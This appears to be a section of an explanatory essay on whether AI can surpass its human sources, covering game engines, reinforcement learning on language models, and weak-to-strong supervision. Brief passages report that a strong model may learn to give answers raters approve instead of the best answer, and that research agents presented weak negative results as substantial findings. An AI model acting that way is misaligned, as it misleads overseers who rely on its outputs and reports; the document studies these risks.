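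ChessFormer exceeded the people it learned from because their scattered mistakes cancelled out, as in a majority vote. A single strong engine makes few random mistakes, so a model trained on its moves has little to gain in this way. Premise 3, that a copy cannot beat its original, therefore describes the engine-trained model fairly well, but not ChessFormer.

A model's performance also depends on how much its training data reveals about each position. In tests with smaller models, those trained on the value of every legal move solved 83% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 66% for those trained only on Stockfish's best move. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the number of examples, since each position yields about 30 move values but only one best move. Records of human games contain only the move the player chose, just as most written text contains only the words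 the writer chose.

### The argument from games to language models

The case for extending the lesson of AlphaGo to language models comes from Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. Their argument that it will not go much further has three parts:

- Models have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that is good enough to improve them.
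- New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in the data, because nobody has made them yet.
- A model that learns to reason from people inherits their mistaken assumptions. One trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes training AI systems with rewards based on measurements such as exam results, the strength of a material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

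Every program in this section that reached superhuman strength used search, self-play or both, rather than only imitating people. TD-Gammon's choice of opening move corrected a mistake that nearly all experts made.

But the second point is weaker than it seems, because a model can combine or extend what its data contains to make discoveries that are absent from it. The history of games also gives no reason to avoid human data at the start. DeepMind's AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's own main example from mathematics, began with human data, as AlphaGo Master did but AlphaGo Zero did not. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, with a program checking each one. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

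In 2026 Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning, without human data. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a planned system that discovers all its knowledge, from movement to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience, with "No pre-training". If the system works, it will show that superintelligence does not require human data, but not that human data caps the ability of systems that start with it.

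### What games supply

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the methods behind AlphaGo did not carry over from simulated games to open-ended problems, where it is unclear what to reward.

The first is a complete set of exact rules. AlphaGo Zero had no human games, but it did have the rules of Go, which told its search what each move would lead to and which moves were legal. (Harris's 2025 article in *Physics World* says that its successor AlphaZero was never taught the rules, but that program had them too.)

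The second is a simulator that costs almost nothing to run. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without harming anyone. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considers letting such a program steer the protons in the Large Hadron Collider, where one bad mistake would send them into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer, another physicist, adds that even harmless experiments take time and money. Simulating the world could avoid these problems, but Sutton, who co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from experience, holds that the world is far more complex than any simulator, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

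Third, a program can determine with certainty who won a game of Go by counting the score at the end, so no expert has to judge the moves.

| Task | Exact rules | Cheap, fast trials | Certain result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon, chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in a formal language such as Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a complete proof |
| Programs that come with tests | Yes | Usually | Only for what the tests cover |
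| Laboratory experiments | Often unknown | No | Measurable, with some error |
| Essays, advice and government policy | No | No | Rarely, or only years later |

Formal mathematics and programming are the fields most like games, but they lack one advantage. In a game, somebody wins however badly both sides play, so a Go program can learn something from its first game even if both players move at random. Tesauro made the same point about backgammon, where the dice and the forward movement of the checkers bring even random games to an end.

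A program that writes random proofs would practically never earn a reward to learn from. If a proof has 20 steps, and only one of 100 possibilities works at each step, the program would find the proof about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. A program that has learned from human proofs to choose the right step half the time would succeed about once in a million attempts, which a computer can manage. In tasks like this, reinforcement learning may be impossible without human data.

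## Reinforcement learning on language models: new abilities or more reliable old ones

AlphaGo Master showed that premise 4 of the ceiling argument, that training after the imitation stage adds no new ability, is false for Go. Researchers disagree about whether it is also false for language models. Some think reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Others think the model already gave good answers occasionally and reinforcement learning only makes it give them more often, which they call sharpening.

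### How training with checkable rewards works

The training needs a collection of problems and a program that can check answers to them. Most of the experiments in this debate use a method called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
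3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It changes the weights so that the tokens of better-than-average answers become more likely and those of worse answers less likely.

The result of the comparison in step 3 is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one.

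If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on exactly the problems a model would have to learn from to extend the range of problems it can solve. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, about 8% of groups of eight will contain a success, but if it solves the problem once in ten billion tries, practically none will.

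This is the best argument for premise 4, since training cannot reward an answer the model never writes. But a model uses the same weights for every problem. What it learns from problems it sometimes solves may therefore carry over to problems it has never solved, though only experiments can show whether it does.

### Counting several attempts

Researchers try to separate new abilities from sharpening by giving the model many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a single problem with a chance p of success on each try,

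pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 1% chance per try, the model finds a right answer within 256 tries 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ of the time, or about 92%. In practice nobody knows p, so testers draw n answers, count the c right ones and work out how many of the possible sets of k answers contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

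Training can improve a model's first answers while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all, as a hypothetical test with two problems shows.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | About 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions did better with one try, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva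 mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version.

In one experiment, the 7-billion-weight model was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on those and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
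| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 on the new ones. By then the model was mostly getting better at problems it had practised, which may be one reason its range narrowed. Yue and colleagues also compared six training methods, and on the new problems the trained models did about as well as the base model. Their pass@256 was between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%.

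The base models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model solved all but one of those.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly. Excluding one unclear case, they found that the model had reached the answer through sound reasoning at least once on five of six problems. The pattern also held in programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

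They concluded that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and stays within its limits. But on the study's project page, they write that they do not claim reinforcement learning can never go further, and that larger models and more training data might change the outcome.

### Getting the gain without the training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, it should be possible to sharpen the base model directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. It aims to draw each complete answer with a probability proportional to

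p(answer)⁴,

where p is the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. This resembles sampling at a temperature of 0.25, except that a temperature acts on one token at a time.

The difference matters when an answer can begin in two ways. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and the other leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and chooses the second opening 84% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and chooses the first opening 61% of the time, because it leads to the most likely answer. In a mathematical problem, a common first step may likewise lead only to poor solutions.

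No program can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximated the result. Their program generates 192 tokens at a time. After each block, it repeats one step ten times: it picks a random earlier point, rewrites the text from there, and keeps or discards the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. This method generates about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, but it needs no training or checker. The table shows the results for single answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights.

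| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, low temperature alone gave two-thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave, and power sampling gave 87% of it. The programming column is weaker evidence, because the trained model had practised only mathematics. MATH500 is also a weak test of whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a similar base model could solve 96% of the MATH500 problems within 256 tries, so reinforcement learning could add little except reliability.

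On harder problems, power sampling did much worse. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it on a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights. Power sampling scored 9.6% and 13.8% on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, no better than always taking the most likely token, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 23% on both. The sampling program may have caused part of the failure, since it more often got stuck in repetition or ran out of space before giving an answer.

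### A few decisions in each answer

To find out where the training made the difference, the same researchers had the base model answer 120 AIME problems. Wherever the trained model's most likely next token differed from the base model's, they used the trained model's token instead. The two differed at about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 times in an average answer.

| Help given to the base model | Correct answers |
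|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| The opening word "Alright", which the trained model always used | 13.2% |
| The same opening, and its own likeliest token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |
| (The trained model alone) | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90% of the gain, and one word at the start recovered a third. The base model's answers also became almost twice as long. With 256 tries, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so a model can become more accurate without losing variety in its answers.

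The base model could not have made the important choices without help, although it wrote 96% of the text, which can be read as evidence for sharpening. Using its own most likely tokens at the same places helped little, and so did fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". Similarly, a chess player who let a grandmaster choose two moves in every fifty would win many more games, but this wouldn't show that the player could have found those moves alone.

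Some of the improvement in short training runs comes from better formatting, not better reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights that was required to put its answer inside a marker. They found the patterns of internal activity that reinforcement learning had strengthened most, many of which related to layout, and added them to the model from before reinforcement learning. Its share of correct, properly marked answers rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5%). The improvement was much smaller when they counted correct answers with or without the marker. Reasoning did improve when they trained for another 2,000 steps, which raised the share of correct answers, regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

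### Training at the edge of a model's competence

As with any model trained on the web, nobody knows which problems were really new to these models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch, with 100 million weights each. (Xiang Yue, of this study, is not the Yang Yue of the earlier one.)

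The problems were artificial arithmetic stories, for example about the numbers of animals in several zoos, and the number of operations set the difficulty. The models were first trained to predict text on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

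On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the same sharpening that Yang Yue's group had seen. On longer problems, the result depended on which problems the model trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, on which the base model had scored close to zero even with 128 tries. The gains disappeared when the training problems were familiar or much too hard.

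This is the clearest evidence against premise 4. The models learned to solve problems longer than any they had practised, so what a model learns from rewards on problems it can solve can carry over to problems it had practically never solved. This may also explain why other studies found only sharpening, because popular mathematics and programming tests resemble material that base models have already seen a lot of.

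A second experiment tested how much exposure to a new setting the base model needs before reinforcement learning. The pretraining data included one kind of story at every level of difficulty, but a second kind only in its simplest form, with two operations. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning could not extend the models' arithmetic to it. At 1% it could, even for problems with 20 operations. Pretraining had to include enough examples of the new setting, but they could be far simpler than the problems the model later learned to solve.

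The length of training may also matter. NVIDIA reports that its 2025 ProRL project expanded the range of problems a model could solve by continuing reinforcement learning for many more steps, although progress eventually plateaued. Its technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a run on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using about 136,000 problems and 16,000 GPU hours. Long runs tend to fail because the model's answers become too alike to learn from. NVIDIA's researchers therefore penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

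The gain was by far the largest on the puzzles, which would make sense if pretraining had covered them least. But pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, can rise either because a model has gained new abilities or because it uses old ones more reliably. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so it was not strictly a base model.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

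In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suspected that sharpening results from the usual order of training, in which a model imitates worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies and trained others on written solutions first.

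Reinforcement learning alone raised the score of a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Its pass@32 also rose. When Bansal and colleagues first trained a copy on written solutions, reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that imitating solutions, rather than reinforcement learning, narrows a model's range.

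That cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also found sharpening in mathematics when they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. Their Qwen models may have seen so many similar problems in pretraining that little remained to discover. Bansal and colleagues also gave their base models 32 tries, while Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with the trained models.

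Direct reinforcement learning helped less on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining made it considerably more effective. A model four times as large started from a higher score but improved no more than the smaller one. The runs on the earliest copies were also unreliable, and some did not improve.

### Predicting the result from existing skills

If the effect depends on what the base model can already do, it should be predictable. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before training, whether the model can carry out each individual skill a problem requires and whether complete correct solutions appear among a feasible number of sampled answers.

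| Single skills | Complete solutions among the samples | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Sharpening: a large gain in pass@1, little at large k |
| Present | Absent or very rare | New combinations of skills, provided that some attempts succeed during training |
| Missing | Absent or very rare | Little, until other training supplies the skills |

The middle row matters most for premise 4. Qu cites an experiment in which models first learned two functions, f and g, separately. They then learned through reinforcement learning to compute f(g(x)), a combination the experimenters had withheld. In Qu's own tests on three small models, models that knew every individual skill could still fail to improve if they never hit on a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the skills, given beforehand, made large gains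 possible.

Cai and colleagues used a similar idea on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a few dozen examples can raise a limit that ordinary reinforcement learning did not, but since a stronger model wrote some of the solutions, it does not show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

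### Why being in the support is a weak limit

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so its support contains every possible sequence of tokens. Defenders of premise 4 often say that a trained model's answers were already in the base model's distribution, but in this strict sense that is true of any text. On their project page, Yue and colleagues consider random typing with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The chance of producing one particular 200-token answer is about one in 10⁸⁹⁵, which is still above zero. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 were also in their base models' support in this sense, so being in the support does not limit what a trained model can do.

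A useful limit has to concern answers that a model could produce in a realistic number of tries. Even then, small improvements in reliability can get a model past that limit. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has the same chance of getting each one right, a small increase in that chance can greatly increase how often it solves the whole problem.

| Chance per step | Chance of all ten | Average number of tries needed |
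|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 90% | 35% | 3 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 |

In the first row, the model can do each step but in practice never solves the whole problem. If the reward comes only at the end, reinforcement learning cannot help, because every attempt fails and every advantage is zero. Yue and colleagues put the limit in about the same place on their project page. They suggest that training might find an answer with a chance of one in 10,000 or 100,000, but is unlikely to find one with a chance of one in ten billion.

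The model needs far fewer tries if the checker can reward each step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) contrasts outcome rewards, which are given once at the end, with step rewards, which show where the model went right. If the model has a 10% chance of getting each step right, it gets the first step right about once in ten tries, and training can reinforce that success before moving on to the next step. Finding all ten steps this way takes about 100 tries. The training itself would need many more, but still far fewer than ten billion. Afterwards, the model can solve in a few tries a problem that it would never have solved before, even though each change only made it more reliable at a step it could already sometimes get right.

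Rewarding steps requires a way to judge them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could judge them because they had generated the problems and knew the correct steps. Adding this check to the reward improved pass@1 by 4 to 5% on problems longer than those in training. Where no such check exists, training on shorter problems first can serve the same purpose. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time solves a two-step problem once in 100 tries. Once it gets each of those two steps right 90% of the time, it can solve a three-step problem 8% of the time, even if it gets the third step right only 10% of the time, and 8% is enough to learn from.

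### What a large number of tries can show

A base model's high pass@k is good evidence that a trained model's success on the same problems is not a wholly new ability, provided the base model solved them by sound reasoning. If the base model fails a problem in all 256 tries, that is much weaker evidence that the ability is new. A model with a 1% chance per try will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time, and a model with a one-in-a-million chance will almost always do so. As Qu notes, no finite number of samples is enough to distinguish a very small probability from zero.

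Yue and colleagues' project page describes four AIME problems that a model called AceReason-Nemotron had solved after reinforcement learning, but that its starting model had failed to solve in 64 tries. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 tries and the last after 5,120. They take this as a sign of the starting model's hidden potential. But a student who needs thousands of attempts, and cannot tell which of them is right, has not solved the problem in any ordinary sense. With problems like these, the same change can be described as a new ability or a more reliable old one, depending on k, the number of tries allowed.

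A fall in pass@256 may also mean that a model's answers have become more alike, not that it has lost a skill. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so loss of variety was only part of the cause.

A more basic problem for the human ceiling is that these tests compare models with other models, on problems whose answers people already know. Suppose a base model could solve a problem that no person can solve, but only once in 1,000 tries. Reinforcement learning that only sharpened the model would make it solve the problem reliably, provided a program could check the answer. Premise 4 therefore supports a human ceiling only if even a base model's rarest successes are within human ability, and pass@k on competition problems cannot show that they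 are.

The models in these studies are also small. The largest had 32 billion weights, most had 8 billion or fewer, and those in the best-controlled experiment had 100 million. DeepSeek-R1, which is now almost two years old, has 671 billion. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models or how much reinforcement learning they use.

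## Human judgement as a limit on training

A model that no longer copies people's answers may still depend on people to judge its own. A program can check a formal proof or count the score in a game of Go, but for essays, advice and most conversation, developers rely on human raters or on models trained to predict human ratings. If raters can't recognise answers better than their own, their judgement could limit how good the model becomes.

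### Training on people's preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets its reward from a second network, the reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and developers commonly train it so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, A's score should be 1 higher than B's. If they choose each answer half the time, the scores should be equal. Reinforcement learning then uses such scores as the reward for the language model's new answers.

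Training on comparisons does not require anyone to write a good answer, because people can often recognise quality that they could not produce. Cunningham compares this to memory, where people recognise a word they have seen more easily than they recall it. Suppose a model writes only as well as an average person. If it produces 100 drafts and a reliable judge picks the best, that draft will on average be better than 99% of what the model writes. Training can then make drafts of that quality common, so the next round of comparisons starts from a higher level.

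Cunningham cites two studies in which raters preferred summaries by models trained this way to summaries written by people, 70% of the time in one study and 80% in the other. However, the raters had explicit criteria, and Cunningham could not tell whether the human writers were trying to meet them.

The method fails when better answers no longer get higher ratings. If a correct proof and a faulty one look equally convincing, raters choose each half the time, and training doesn't favour the correct one. If they choose the faulty proof 60% of the time because it reads more smoothly, training makes faulty proofs more common. The crowd workers made this kind of mistake when they gave ChatGPT's imitators high ratings for their confident style. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder case, in which a future model writes a million lines of complicated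 code and people can't reliably judge whether it does what the user wanted, or even whether it is safe to run.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

A model trained on poor judges' ratings can still be good, because it can generalise from flawed ratings as it can from flawed examples. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how well people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. They had no such model in 2023, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

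They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which showed how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

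If the teacher scores 60, the student 80 and the model trained on correct labels 90, the PGR is 20/30, or 67%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
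| 22 sets of language questions, for example on ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student, by also training the student to trust its own confident answers |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Higher when two models of intermediate size passed the labels on |
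| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points higher when the student first learned to predict the text of the answers |

In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models outperformed their weaker supervisors in nearly every setting, so a supervisor's ability is not a strict upper limit. But the results were worst on predicting human preferences, which is what a reward model has to do. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

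The proposed explanation for the students' success is that the labels did not have to teach them anything new. A model that can write complicated programs probably has some internal representation of whether a program works. Even unreliable labels can show the model that this is what it is being asked to judge.

This explanation also limits what the experiment shows about a human ceiling. The large model had learned from text by people with far more knowledge than the small model, and that text probably included similar questions. Knowledge that no person has might be harder to draw out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used image networks pretrained without labels. Their teacher, the older network AlexNet, classified 56.6% of test images correctly. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, which gives a PGR of 42%. The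 student therefore outperformed its teacher without having seen the task in pretraining, although AlexNet was still far below human ability.

### Random and systematic errors

How far a student can surpass its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher marks answers as right or wrong and mislabels a random 20% of them. Nothing about an answer predicts whether the teacher will misjudge it, so the student fits the labels best by learning what makes an answer right. With enough examples, the teacher's mistakes have little effect on what the student learns.

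Now suppose the teacher also misjudges 20% of the answers, but always by marking long wrong answers as right. Length predicts the label, so a student that learns this habit fits the labels better than one that learns which answers are right, and more examples make the habit easier to learn.

Burns and colleagues tested both situations on science questions. When they built the teacher so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student was barely more accurate than the teacher. When they instead flipped labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the teacher's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In an extreme test, they put the teacher's opinion into each question, so that the student only had to repeat it, and the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

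Students often learned the correct pattern first and the teacher's errors later. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on language questions by 15 points, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teachers are people. A large model has had little practice predicting a small model's mistakes, but it has trained on trillions of tokens of human text and may predict human raters' mistakes very well. It could then learn to give the answer a rater would approve instead of the best answer it can work out.

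Li and Cai (2026) show mathematically in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a teacher's accuracy does not determine how much a student gains, at least when the student learns linearly. The student takes on the teacher's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the teachers' error had a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student added an error of 2 of its own. The student's error would then be 3 if it took on only the smaller part and 6 if it took on only the larger part.

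Comparing several raters does not reveal an error they all share. If every rater scores long answers two points too high, their scores still agree perfectly. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled examples can't reveal such an error, but that a set of verified answers can supply the missing information. Human judgement therefore limits training less when developers can check at least some of the ratings against the facts.

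### What later studies found

Theorists have since proposed several reasons why students beat their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the student's greater capacity, stronger pressure towards simple solutions, and stopping training before the student absorbs all the teacher's errors. In theory, the student can do much better than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that the student's error can shrink with the square of the teacher's in one simple kind of network, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter.

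Pretraining seems to be essential for a language model to beat its teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of copies of language models saved at different points in pretraining. The early copies failed to beat their teachers, and the ability appeared fairly abruptly later. This supports the idea that labels mainly draw out what a student already knows. In the paper's mathematical model, the student improves at first, then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias.

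Better methods can close much of the gap, at least on some tasks. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that some models recovered up to 100% of the performance gap in mathematics after both the labels and the selection of questions were improved. But according to *Trust Functions* (2026), earlier studies generally found that a gap remained, and confidently wrong labels did the most harm when the test questions differed from the training questions.

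The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a model with 4 billion weights on labels from one with 0.5 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23% on chat preferences. The agents reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached 94% in mathematics and 47% in programming. A method from the same project produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system.

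The student never trained on correct labels, but the agents could submit their predictions without limit to a program that scored them against the correct answers. These scores guided the agents' search for a method. On a task that people cannot judge and no program can check, there would be no verified answers to score against.

### Where human opinion is the standard

On some tasks, such as saying what a sentence means, people's judgement determines the right answer, so "superhuman" has little meaning. Cunningham also cites content moderation, where the correct decision is usually whatever most of the paid raters, or a senior employee, would decide. Cunningham explains that models beat the human score on reading tests either because they are more consistent than people or because the test compares amateurs' answers with experts' answers.

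A model could outperform people even at tasks where human judgement defines success. Only an audience can decide whether a joke is funny, but a model could write one that the audience finds funnier than any a person has written. Training on human preferences suits such tasks well, because the ratings measure what the developer wants.

Other tasks have an answer that doesn't depend on opinion but takes years or a great deal of money to find out, such as whether a school reform improves children's reading. If developers train a model on experts' ratings of proposed reforms, they reward it for proposals that sound right to experts, including any that would fail. Human judgement most plausibly limits models on tasks like these, though training on measured results can take them past that limit, as training on game results did for backgammon programs.

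One possible response to this problem is to train only on cases that people can judge reliably and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles. Models trained on puzzles with difficulty ratings up to 900 or 1200 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on those rated above 2000 they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models did better on language questions, where training on easy examples often gave good results on questions of all difficulties.

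### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

If training depends on reliable rewards, models should improve fastest where a program can check the result. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to the web and computing power. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

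The agents did all the programming without help and proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. Wen and colleagues' agents worked in the same field and far outperformed human researchers, but they had a single score to improve.

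Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, while the agents had six days, and no human team attempted the task under the same conditions. Some AI-generated papers have passed blind peer review. One of three manuscripts by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop, and a main conference accepted a paper that people had helped another system, Zochi, to prepare. Kirgis and colleagues reply that peer review is a poor measure, because a leading AI conference would reject about half of the papers it accepts if it repeated the process. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

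The experiment is stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to repeat such tests with successive models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Anthropic suggests that progress on verifiable tasks could help narrow the gap if better ways of learning from weak teachers made it possible to train models to judge "fuzzier" work.

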